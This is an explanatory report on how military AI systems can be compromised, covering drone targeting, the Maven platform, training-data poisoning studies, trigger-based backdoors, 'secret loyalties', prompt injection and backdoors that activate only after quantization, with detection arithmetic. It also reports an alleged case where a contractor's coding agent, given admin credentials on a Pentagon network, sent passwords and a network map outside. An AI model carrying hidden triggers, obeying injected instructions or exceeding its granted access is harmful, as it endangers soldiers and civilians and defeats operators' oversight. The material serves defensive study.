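# Compromised AI systems in military use, and the security required of AI developers

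## Military uses of AI and what it means for a system to be compromised

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in images, sort intelligence, propose targets, write software and run operations on computer networks. An AI system is compromised when someone changes or gains control of its data, weights, code or settings without the operator's authorisation. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it does. The damage a compromise can do depends mostly on what the system is allowed to do by itself and on where, if anywhere, a person checks its output before an irreversible action. Both vary considerably between the kinds of AI now in military service.

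### What the systems may do, and who checks them

Perception systems interpret the output of a camera or other sensor, and a weapon can use that interpretation to steer. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the "target lock" that many Ukrainian attack drones now carry. The operator finds the target on the drone's video and marks it for the guidance software, which then tracks it. If Russian jamming cuts the satellite navigation, the video or the command link in the last seconds of flight, the drone carries on to the marked target. The human check therefore comes before the lock, and nobody can call off the attack once the command link has failed. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that every system in the field keeps a person meaningfully involved, above all in choosing the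 target.

In a looser arrangement, an operator guides a drone to an area, and the drone searches for and identifies a target on its own if contact fails. An expert describes such drones in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, but expects operators to remain for some time because a navigation error on a long flight could cause such a drone to attack friendly forces or civilians. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, adds that the software compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand, so changing those examples can change what the drone attacks.

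Whether any of this counts as an "autonomous weapon" is unsettled because, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what the term means. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is nevertheless working towards an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the next steps in December, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

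Decision-support systems leave the decision to fire to people but change the information they base it on. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and the company Palantir developed (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts, and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Language models, which read and produce text, do part of this work. The government disclosed in court filings of June 2026 that a version of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, ran inside Maven during operations against Iran. According to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), the Pentagon has replaced the AI company Anthropic with its rival OpenAI for the Maven project.

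Formally, a commander decides whether to act on Maven's recommendations. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026 reprinted by NDTV, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". It is harder to say how effective this human check is. According to Pentagon officials cited by Terrill, the Pentagon used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, or about 21 an hour around the clock. Many people can share that work, but a person who reviews a target through the system's own summary of the evidence has no independent view of it. The Pentagon also expects the human role to shrink. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that humans currently initiate actions, and anticipates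 "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

An agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or operate other software, so it can do more than answer questions. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent his team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). When agents write code, humans can most naturally check their work by reviewing the code before it runs. The Pentagon has started to regulate AI-assisted coding with guidance that took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

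A disputed case from earlier in 2026 illustrates how much authority an agent can acquire without anyone intending it. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, a contractor connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon environment that several intelligence agencies use. The environment was on the department's unclassified network. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* adds that the contractor gave the agent login credentials, which provided administrative access and let it bypass the usual login controls. The agent could write and commit code and create cloud servers. It ran for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. If WIRED's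 sources are right, the only human safeguard was the contractor who had delegated the work to the agent. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and there is no public evidence that an attacker exploited the episode.

### How many people use them

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that monthly users of AI had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. Military Times described these users as "federal employees", but they were almost certainly Pentagon personnel. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, records that Michael gave the same two numbers for the department's personnel in May, though he said then that the growth had taken a year. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5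 million*, describes the monthly users as daily users.

Later figures for GenAI.mil do not quite agree either. The Pentagon opened this platform in December 2025 to give service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel "have used" it and that about half a million use generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of up to 2 million people a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The number of people who have ever used a platform cannot be smaller than the number who use it in a week, so the two officials must have counted different things or relied on data from different dates. Mazol's figures are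 more informative because they separate people who have tried the platform (a little over half the department) from near-daily users (about one in six).

Most of that use has little to do with weapons. The Pentagon presented GenAI.mil as a tool for back-office functions and similar tasks, and it now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. Two developments bring the platform closer to operations. Staff have used it to build some 100,000 agents, and Mazol said the department will also put the leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

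Far fewer people use Maven, but they use it for much graver purposes. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Stanley credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This consolidation makes the work faster, but it also means that one successful intrusion would reach commands that previously relied on separate tools.

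### Why "compromised code" is too narrow

In ordinary software, a programmer writes out what the machine should do, so a patient reviewer can in principle find a malicious instruction by reading the code. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, contrasts this with how AI models are made. Developers do write code for a model, but that code is mostly a recipe for multiplying and adding numbers, and the numbers themselves determine how the model behaves.

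A model's output is *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* is the input (an image, a question, a file of code), *θ* is the full list of weights, often billions of them, and *f* is the fixed arithmetic that combines the two. Training sets the weights without programmers choosing any of them individually. It starts with more or less random weights. The developer's computers then run the model on examples from a data set, measure how far each output is from the desired one, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

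Two models can share every line of code and behave in opposite ways because their weights differ. Someone who changes the training data changes the weights, and therefore the behaviour, without touching the code. Weights are hard to inspect because a single weight means nothing on its own. Researchers can extract some information from them, but nobody can read them like a program. A digital signature on the weights file proves only that the file is the one the developer signed, so it will still be valid if the training data contained poisoned examples.

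Hidden behaviour usually appears only when the input contains a particular condition, called a trigger. In the notation above, the altered weights *θ′* give *f*(*x*, *θ′*) ≈ *f*(*x*, *θ*) for almost every input, but a very different output for the few inputs that contain the trigger. Testers who do not know the trigger will therefore see a normal model. Banerjee and Aarne's examples of triggers include a phrase, a visual marker on the battlefield, and contextual signs that the model is working on US government software. A language model may also follow instructions hidden in a document it has been asked only to read, a weakness that no inspection of code or weights would reveal in advance.

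### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists have long classified failures by which of three properties a system loses. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. An AI system's secrets include its weights, its training data, and what users ask and receive. Integrity means that no one has changed the system or its data without authorisation. Availability means that the system works when people need it.

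A loss of confidentiality can matter more with AI than with a filing system, because a model's answers may be more sensitive than the documents it draws on. MeriTalk quotes Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom on a hypothetical model with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. When someone asks which units are likely to struggle over the next 60 days, the model produces an assessment of military weakness that none of the documents contained. An opponent who can read the reply learns of those weaknesses even though the system still works as intended. An attack that overloads the data centre behind a targeting platform in the middle of a campaign would cause a loss of availability, which the staff would notice within minutes. If an opponent instead alters the platform so that it overlooks one type of missile launcher, the platform stays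 online, leaks nothing and gives confident answers, and the staff continue to act on them.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had less attention than availability or confidentiality. Suppliers lose money when a service goes down, so market incentives already protect availability. The research organisation RAND has produced a framework for keeping model weights secret, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity.

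Attacks on a model's integrity are classed by purpose as sabotage or subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its task, as when an opponent degrades a recognition system until it confuses trucks with rocket launchers. Subversion makes the model act in the attacker's interest. Banerjee and Aarne's military example is a drone that works normally until its camera picks up a particular visual marker, then malfunctions or does not engage. This is subversion, even though the drone fails at its job, because it fails only where the attacker wants it to and passes every test that lacks the marker.

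Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage an easier problem than subversion, partly because routine measurement reveals a general loss of performance. They also thought sabotage by states unlikely at the time, partly because AI was not yet instrumental to developing weapons, but they expected this to change as AI became central to weapons systems. Maven's part in the strikes on Iran suggests that this change is well under way. They describe a range of subversion. A crude political slant is fairly easy to find by asking a model the same sort of question many times. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, is harder to find and already feasible. At the far end of the range is a secret loyalty, a disposition to advance someone's interests across many situations without any fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not scheme on an attacker's behalf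 but might soon be able to.

### Tampering, copying and control by the supplier

People use the word "compromised" for situations that call for different defences. The clearest case is tampering, in which someone without the authority to do so changes a system that the military relies on. That could be a foreign intelligence service or a bribed engineer at the developer. The system loses its integrity, and it may mislead the military or act against it.

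Copying is different because the military's own system may remain untouched. Someone steals a model's weights, or downloads weights that a developer has published openly, and alters the copy, for example by removing the safeguards against dangerous requests. Theft begins as a loss of confidentiality, which doesn't apply to weights that were already public. In either case, the danger is that an opponent has a capable tool. Michael voiced a similar concern in June about a category of "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, and named Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find ways to exploit software flaws.

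The supplier can also restrict what its model will do and may be able to change it after delivery. Whether this counts as a compromise is disputed. The most visible dispute is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to allow unrestricted use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Il Foglio, administration officials accused the company of endangering an operation and its personnel through the model's built-in safeguards, while company executives said the Pentagon had breached Anthropic's guidelines on how its models may be used. In August and September 2026, two federal courts reached conflicting results on whether the Pentagon could exclude the company as a supply-chain risk.

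By the definition of a compromised system, a restriction that the operator knew of and accepted in a contract is not an unauthorised change, however inconvenient it proves in wartime. A supplier that altered a deployed model without the operator's consent would have compromised it, even with good motives. The case is harder when a supplier has the technical means to make such a change but has not used them. The system's integrity is intact, but the operator has only the supplier's word, and whatever access controls the operator can impose, as assurance that it will remain so.

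## How a compromise enters an AI system

Many parties besides the supplier can change a military AI system. The AI supply chain is everyone and everything that contributes to a deployed system, including data, base models, software libraries, hosting, integrators and updates. For example, an army headquarters might use an assistant that summarises intelligence reports. A developer first trains a general language model on text from the public web (pretraining), then on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests (post-training). An integrator downloads this model, trains it a little more on military reports (fine-tuning), compresses it to run on the headquarters' own computers and connects it to a store of documents. Updates follow for as long as the assistant is in service. Different people have a chance to interfere at each step, and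 interference leaves different traces depending on the step.

### Text from the public web

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pretraining data. A model that summarizes military reports might learn a backdoor that makes it omit a certain unit's movements whenever a report contains a particular phrase. The developer can search the data before training, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of words, and testing the model afterwards may miss a backdoor.

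Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

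The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger word, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

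The researchers then gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for models of every size by the end of training, while output without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any size. Larger models were no more resistant. The charts in Anthropic's account of the study put the final rise at about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest.

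The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which makes 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens in total. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was:

- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model, or about one token in 29,000
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest, or about one token in 620,000

The share of poisoned examples probably matters so little partly because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution. Clean text probably also does little to remove the backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger, though it seems to have some effect. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, but the backdoor slowly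 weakened when they continued training the model on clean text alone.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

The study's largest model was small by the standards of frontier systems, and producing gibberish is much simpler than leaking files or writing subtly flawed code. Anthropic notes that earlier work had found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or drop their safeguards. The researchers also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, which a military assistant would have gone through. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore says the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex rule for leaking data in a frontier model. The near-constant number of poisoned documents may also depend on the conditions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data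 Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison varies with how far its training has progressed as well as with its size.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned only this pretraining text. They then used clean post-training to turn every model into an agent that could run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker, who could change what the program did at any time without altering the model again.

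The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger agents. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was a kind of file path that can occur in ordinary work, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The figures for the smaller agents were 51.9% and 13.1%. A rarer trigger, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of requests in the largest agent. Counting one success in 32 attempts overstates how often a single attempt would succeed, although an agent that thousands of people use every day gives an attacker many attempts. The poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

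A dose of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents, which made up 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the volume in the 250-document study. With the rarer trigger, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, against 20.0% in a comparable run at the full dose. They trained only one model at the low dose, and an intermediate dose gave an even lower 0.8%, so the exact value means little. A harmful behaviour can evidently survive later training, but nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents are enough to make it dependable.

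Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence on model size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before instruction training, the bias was about equally strong in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies covered different model sizes and planted different kinds of content. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, where later training can correct it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. This could explain the different results, but neither study tested it.

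### Whether planted text reaches the training set

In all these experiments the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get it past the developer's collection and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text planted in the comment sections of web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers take training text, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that any one attempt succeeds:

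0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The true number could be much higher, because they posted nothing on real websites, which may block automated comments. They also tested only one openly published set of filters. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. This step removed gibberish poison of the kind used in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived it.

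State-linked material has already reached Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traced the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that mass-produce articles with AI. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To test whether such material ends up in a model, DFRLab gave a large Llama model from Meta the opening sentence of known articles. The model predates most of the Pravda articles. It completed a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

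Memorised propaganda is a much cruder effect than a backdoor, and a model that can complete a propaganda article will not necessarily repeat its claims when asked an ordinary question. But the finding shows that a state's text can pass through a large developer's filters into the model's weights. Whether it does depends heavily on luck. Many pages from a Chinese network, for instance, reached the archive without their content because of how their designers had built them.

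### The DeepSeek R1 case

One claim of successful poisoning outside the laboratory concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator kept a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, for more than 25 models. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its safeguards in response to a request that referred to Pliny's work, even without a live internet connection. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository. A participant in online discussions in July 2024 had predicted that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models, and the timing fits.

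The case is poorly documented. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator infer what was in the training data from the model's behaviour. They offer no confirmation from DeepSeek and no controlled comparison, for example with a version of R1 trained without the repository. One of them also wrote the text in question, and the article presents a social media post by the other as confirmation.

The security company HiddenLayer found R1 vulnerable to several known jailbreak techniques, so the success of one more prompt is weak evidence of poisoning. A model trained on discussions of Pliny's work might also imitate it without having been poisoned. Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, but according to the technology news site The Stack, that attack used the model's search tool to fetch text that Pliny had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a threat researcher at Cato Networks,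 classed it as prompt injection but said it could become data poisoning if a model trained on the same repositories.

Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless cite R1 as an example of a successful backdoor and as proof that such attacks already happen. A more cautious reading is that public text about jailbreaks probably reached R1's training data and may have made the model easier to misuse. Even if it did, nothing in the account suggests that anyone could have used this weakness to make R1 act against an unsuspecting user.

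### Contractors, base models and fine-tuning

Post-training and fine-tuning use far fewer examples than pretraining, and people write or label many of them. Contractors might write sample summaries for the assistant or rank its attempts. For a targeting system, they mark which objects in an image are tanks. A contractor who mislabels every vehicle with a certain marking could teach the system to overlook vehicles that carry it. A second person who labels a sample of the same images might notice the errors, and a record of who labelled each image would help to trace the bad labels.

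Souly and colleagues tested this stage too, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For the Llama model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because the number of poisoned examples again decided the outcome. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply such data, but that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web.

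Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, since most of it comes from private sources. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. Outsiders have less access, but if a developer trains on users' ratings, a coordinated group could give high ratings to the answers it wants to encourage.

Better filters may not keep poisoned examples out of training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a data poisoning attack that still worked after a different model had paraphrased every example. The attack succeeded on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, even a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked could not pick out the poisoned examples. An integrator who buys a set of sample summaries may therefore learn more from checking who produced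 it than from reading it.

The integrator also inherits whatever is in the base model. If the original developer's training data was poisoned, the effects may survive clean fine-tuning, as they did through every later training stage in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. Someone could also publish an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name, or replace the genuine weights with a version poisoned elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about such swaps, and propose that developers sign each saved version of the weights so that the next recipient can detect a substitution.

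### Model files, software libraries and compression

A downloaded model comes with ordinary software that loads the weights and runs the calculations. The developers of this software can insert malicious code, as can anyone who takes over a developer's account or the site that hosts the files. That code can copy the headquarters' documents or take control of the computer as soon as someone loads the model, without changing what the model has learned. HiddenLayer warns of this danger for organisations that run R1 on their own machines, because one setting allows code supplied with the model to run there.

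Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the model repository at the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's agents broke into the site two months later. Vectra AI sells security products and is passing on other people's findings, so the case deserves some caution, but it illustrates why popularity is a poor guide to safety. Such malware is easier to detect than a backdoor in the weights, because security staff can scan the files for known malware, load the model on an isolated machine and watch for unexpected network traffic.

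Integrators often compress a model by quantization, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on small devices. Whoever prepares the compressed version can alter it. Experiments have shown that a malicious developer can also build a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves once compressed. Tests on the original model would miss this, so the headquarters has to test the version it will use.

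### After delivery

Once deployed, the assistant reads material that its developers have never seen. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in this material so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the documents as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from text in the documents. Anyone who can get the assistant to read a document can try it, including the sender of an email, the owner of a web page, and an enemy who expects troops to capture and scan his papers.

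A successful injection could make the assistant omit a fact from a summary. If the assistant has tools, it could also delete files or send them elsewhere. The injection doesn't change the weights, but the document that carried the instructions is evidence if the operator keeps it. Removing the document ends the problem, whereas DFRLab argues that only full retraining can remove harmful content from the weights. However, the fading of the language-switching backdoor suggests that further clean training may sometimes help. An attacker can combine the two methods by planting a backdoor in pretraining and later sending a document that contains its trigger.

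Each update can introduce a compromise at any of the earlier stages. A headquarters that tested its assistant thoroughly in spring may be running different weights by summer. The supplier or an intruder in its release system can make such a change, and one bad update could reach every customer at once. A signature would reveal that someone had replaced the update on its way to the customer, but not that a fault arose at the supplier. To look for such a fault, the customer has to repeat its tests on each new version and compare the results with the old ones.

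People with access can reach several of these stages and know what others will check. An administrator at the headquarters could change the assistant's standing instructions or the documents it searches, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. An engineer at the developer could edit the weights, but Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits fairly easy to detect, because weights set to zero are visible in the file and random changes make the model's error jump compared with saved versions. Logs of who changed what are the obvious safeguard, if the people they record cannot alter them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore worry about senior executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

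### Who could do it, and by which route

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers on AI integrity. States have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging industrial control systems, though the risk of exposure and retaliation restrains them. Insiders come next, rated moderately likely. These groups overlap because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. Terrorist groups are about as likely as insiders to try but less likely to succeed, and would probably have to settle for crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne also include AI agents with goals of their own, which might one day tamper with the training of their successors.

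They leave out criminals, reasoning that ransomware and data theft pay better. The Stack, by contrast, assumes that well-funded criminals already follow attacks on language models closely. The two disagree partly because they consider different stages. A subtle bias in an intelligence assistant is hard to sell, but criminals routinely steal passwords, and malware in a popular model file can steal them from everyone who downloads it. Criminals could then sell their access to a military contractor's network to a state.

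Analysts also disagree about the most likely route. Banerjee and Aarne rank training-data poisoning first and give direct changes to the weights lower priority because they are easier to detect. They concede that poisoning the public web is "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot control what survives filtering or what the model learns from it. Anthropic likewise argues that the difficulty of getting text into a training set has always limited attackers more than the number of documents they need. It adds that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method. *Phantom Transfer* weakens that argument, because inspection helps only if the defender can recognise the poison.

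Kevin Breen of the security firm Immersive Labs told The Stack that breaking into the training data of a company such as Google or OpenAI would be incredibly difficult. He said it would be much easier to poison the outside sources a model draws on later, through web browsing, fine-tuning or a searchable store of documents. Vectra AI found no figure for how often data poisoning occurs in the analyst reports and surveys it checked, so there are no statistics to test his claim.

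The most likely route into a military system probably depends on what the attacker wants. Prompt injection takes little time or money, so it suits an enemy who wants to disrupt one operation and can get the system to process a document. An intelligence service that wants a particular targeting system to ignore its country's vehicles for years has more reason to recruit a labelling contractor or an engineer, who can choose the training examples and knows which system will be trained on them.

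## Effects on targeting, intelligence and command

An attacker can turn an altered model into a military loss only if four conditions are met. The attacker must have access to the model's data or weights, and the trigger must occur in the field at a useful moment. The system must also have enough authority for its output to change what people or weapons do, and the people who check that output must miss the fault. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the attack would succeed one time in sixteen (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The conditions are not really independent, because a well-placed insider can make several of them more likely at once.

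### Recognition systems that overlook or misidentify vehicles

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that poisoned training images could make a recognition system miss enemy forces or mistake friendly ones for hostile. Human review is more likely to catch the second error. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined a US force that uses AI to search camera images, radar images and intercepted signals for a valuable enemy asset. People can look at only a small part of this material, so they review what the AI flags. If the AI reports a friendly tank as hostile, a reviewer sees the image and can ask which units are in the area, but no reviewer sees the image if the AI overlooks an enemy launcher.

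To hide vehicles this way, an attacker needs help from someone who labels or supplies the training images, such as a bribed contractor. The attacker's army then has to put the chosen marking on every vehicle it wants to protect and keep the marking visible through mud, darkness and camouflage nets. The method also depends on nobody on the other side noticing that the missed vehicles share a marking.

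Making a system attack its own side is harder still. The attacker can't paint a trigger on the victim's vehicles, so it has to be something those vehicles already carry, such as a recognition panel. But the trigger will then also appear in the victim's exercises and acceptance tests, where the victim would soon notice a system reporting friendly vehicles as hostile.

Combining different kinds of sensor offers the best protection. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduces the risk from attacks designed to hide objects. They studied attacks on a model's inputs rather than planted backdoors, but the same reasoning applies to backdoors if the attacker has poisoned only one of the models. A painted marking that stops the camera model from detecting a vehicle does not affect a radio receiver. A cheap attack drone with a single camera lacks this check. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's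 *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), however, people still fly battlefield drones remotely, and an operator can see a truck on the video screen whether or not the software recognises it. A drone that searches for targets without an operator is much more exposed because no one is watching for what the software misses.

Hershkovitz worries most about satellites, because a poisoned classifier of satellite images might run for months before anyone found the fault. His claim that neither human observers nor other sensors can check such a system seems too strong, since an analyst can look at the same image and a second satellite can photograph the same place. In practice, though, few analysts will spend time on images that the classifier has marked as empty.

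### Translations that reverse friend and enemy

A translation tool that reverses one word can put a friendly patrol on a target list, even though the tool controls no weapons. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, tested whether a model could pass its checks and make this mistake only after compression. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a translation model on a public site. A military user downloads it, tests it at full precision and compresses it to run on a handheld device in places without a reliable connection. Compression activates the fault, so the messages need no trigger phrase.

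This is possible because quantization rounds the weights, so many different full-precision models become the same compressed model. Testing one version is therefore not enough to certify the other.

Dardini and colleagues tested two translation models from Meta, NLLB-200 and M2M100, each with a little over a billion parameters. The models translated 1,000 English messages, written in the style of military radio traffic such as patrol and checkpoint reports, into Ukrainian. The researchers measured the share of friend-or-foe terms that the models reversed. They measured general translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference.

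| Model | Version | Friend-foe terms reversed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Full precision | 0.00% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit (NF4) | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | Full precision | 0.00% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit (NF4) | 85.02% | 31.30 |

The compressed models still translated most of each message sensibly. In one of the paper's examples, "Hostile personnel at checkpoint" becomes "Friendly personnel at checkpoint", and nothing in the sentence would alert a reader to the error. In another, an order to hold fire on an allied target becomes an order to hold fire on an enemy, which a soldier might well question. BLEU scores fell by two to six points after compression, so a strict quality test might have raised suspicion, though it would not have identified the cause.

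The experiment shows that the attack can work under controlled conditions. Dardini and colleagues did not test a live military system, and they do not assume that all armed forces skip the second round of testing. A language model wrote the messages from templates with a small, fixed vocabulary for friend and enemy, which probably made the reversal easier to teach than with real radio traffic. They ran each experiment once and tested no large models. In a separate experiment, 8-bit compression of NLLB-200 produced 83.99% reversal instead of 55.96%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

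The attacker also has to know how the victim will compress the model. Dardini and colleagues built the attack for 8-bit compression, and its success varied widely when they used other methods. For NLLB-200, the reversal rate was 46.33% with the NF4 method but only 5.12% with two other 4-bit methods. For M2M100, it fell from 86.44% to about 6% with every 4-bit method they tried. An insider at the integrator would know the method, but an outsider who publishes a model has to guess.

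According to Dardini and colleagues, testing the compressed version would have exposed the fault in all their experiments if the test had specifically covered friend-or-foe terms.

### How long a spot check takes

Even if nobody tests the compressed model, a reversal rate of 85% would soon be noticed in service. Suppose that a headquarters translates 200 reports a day and a bilingual officer compares a random 5% of them, or 10 reports, with the originals. If 85% of reports contain a reversed term, the chance that none of those 10 does is 0.15¹⁰, or about six in a billion, so the officer will almost certainly find the fault on the first day.

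A patient attacker would choose a rarer fault. Suppose that the model reverses friend and enemy in only one report per 1,000, perhaps when a particular unit's name occurs. The officer will then check 1,000 reports, on average, before meeting a faulty one:

1,000 reports ÷ 10 checks a day = 100 days

By then the headquarters will have received 20,000 translations, about 20 of them wrong. The time to detection also varies widely around the average, with a 37% chance that the fault is still unseen after 100 days and a 5% chance after 300.

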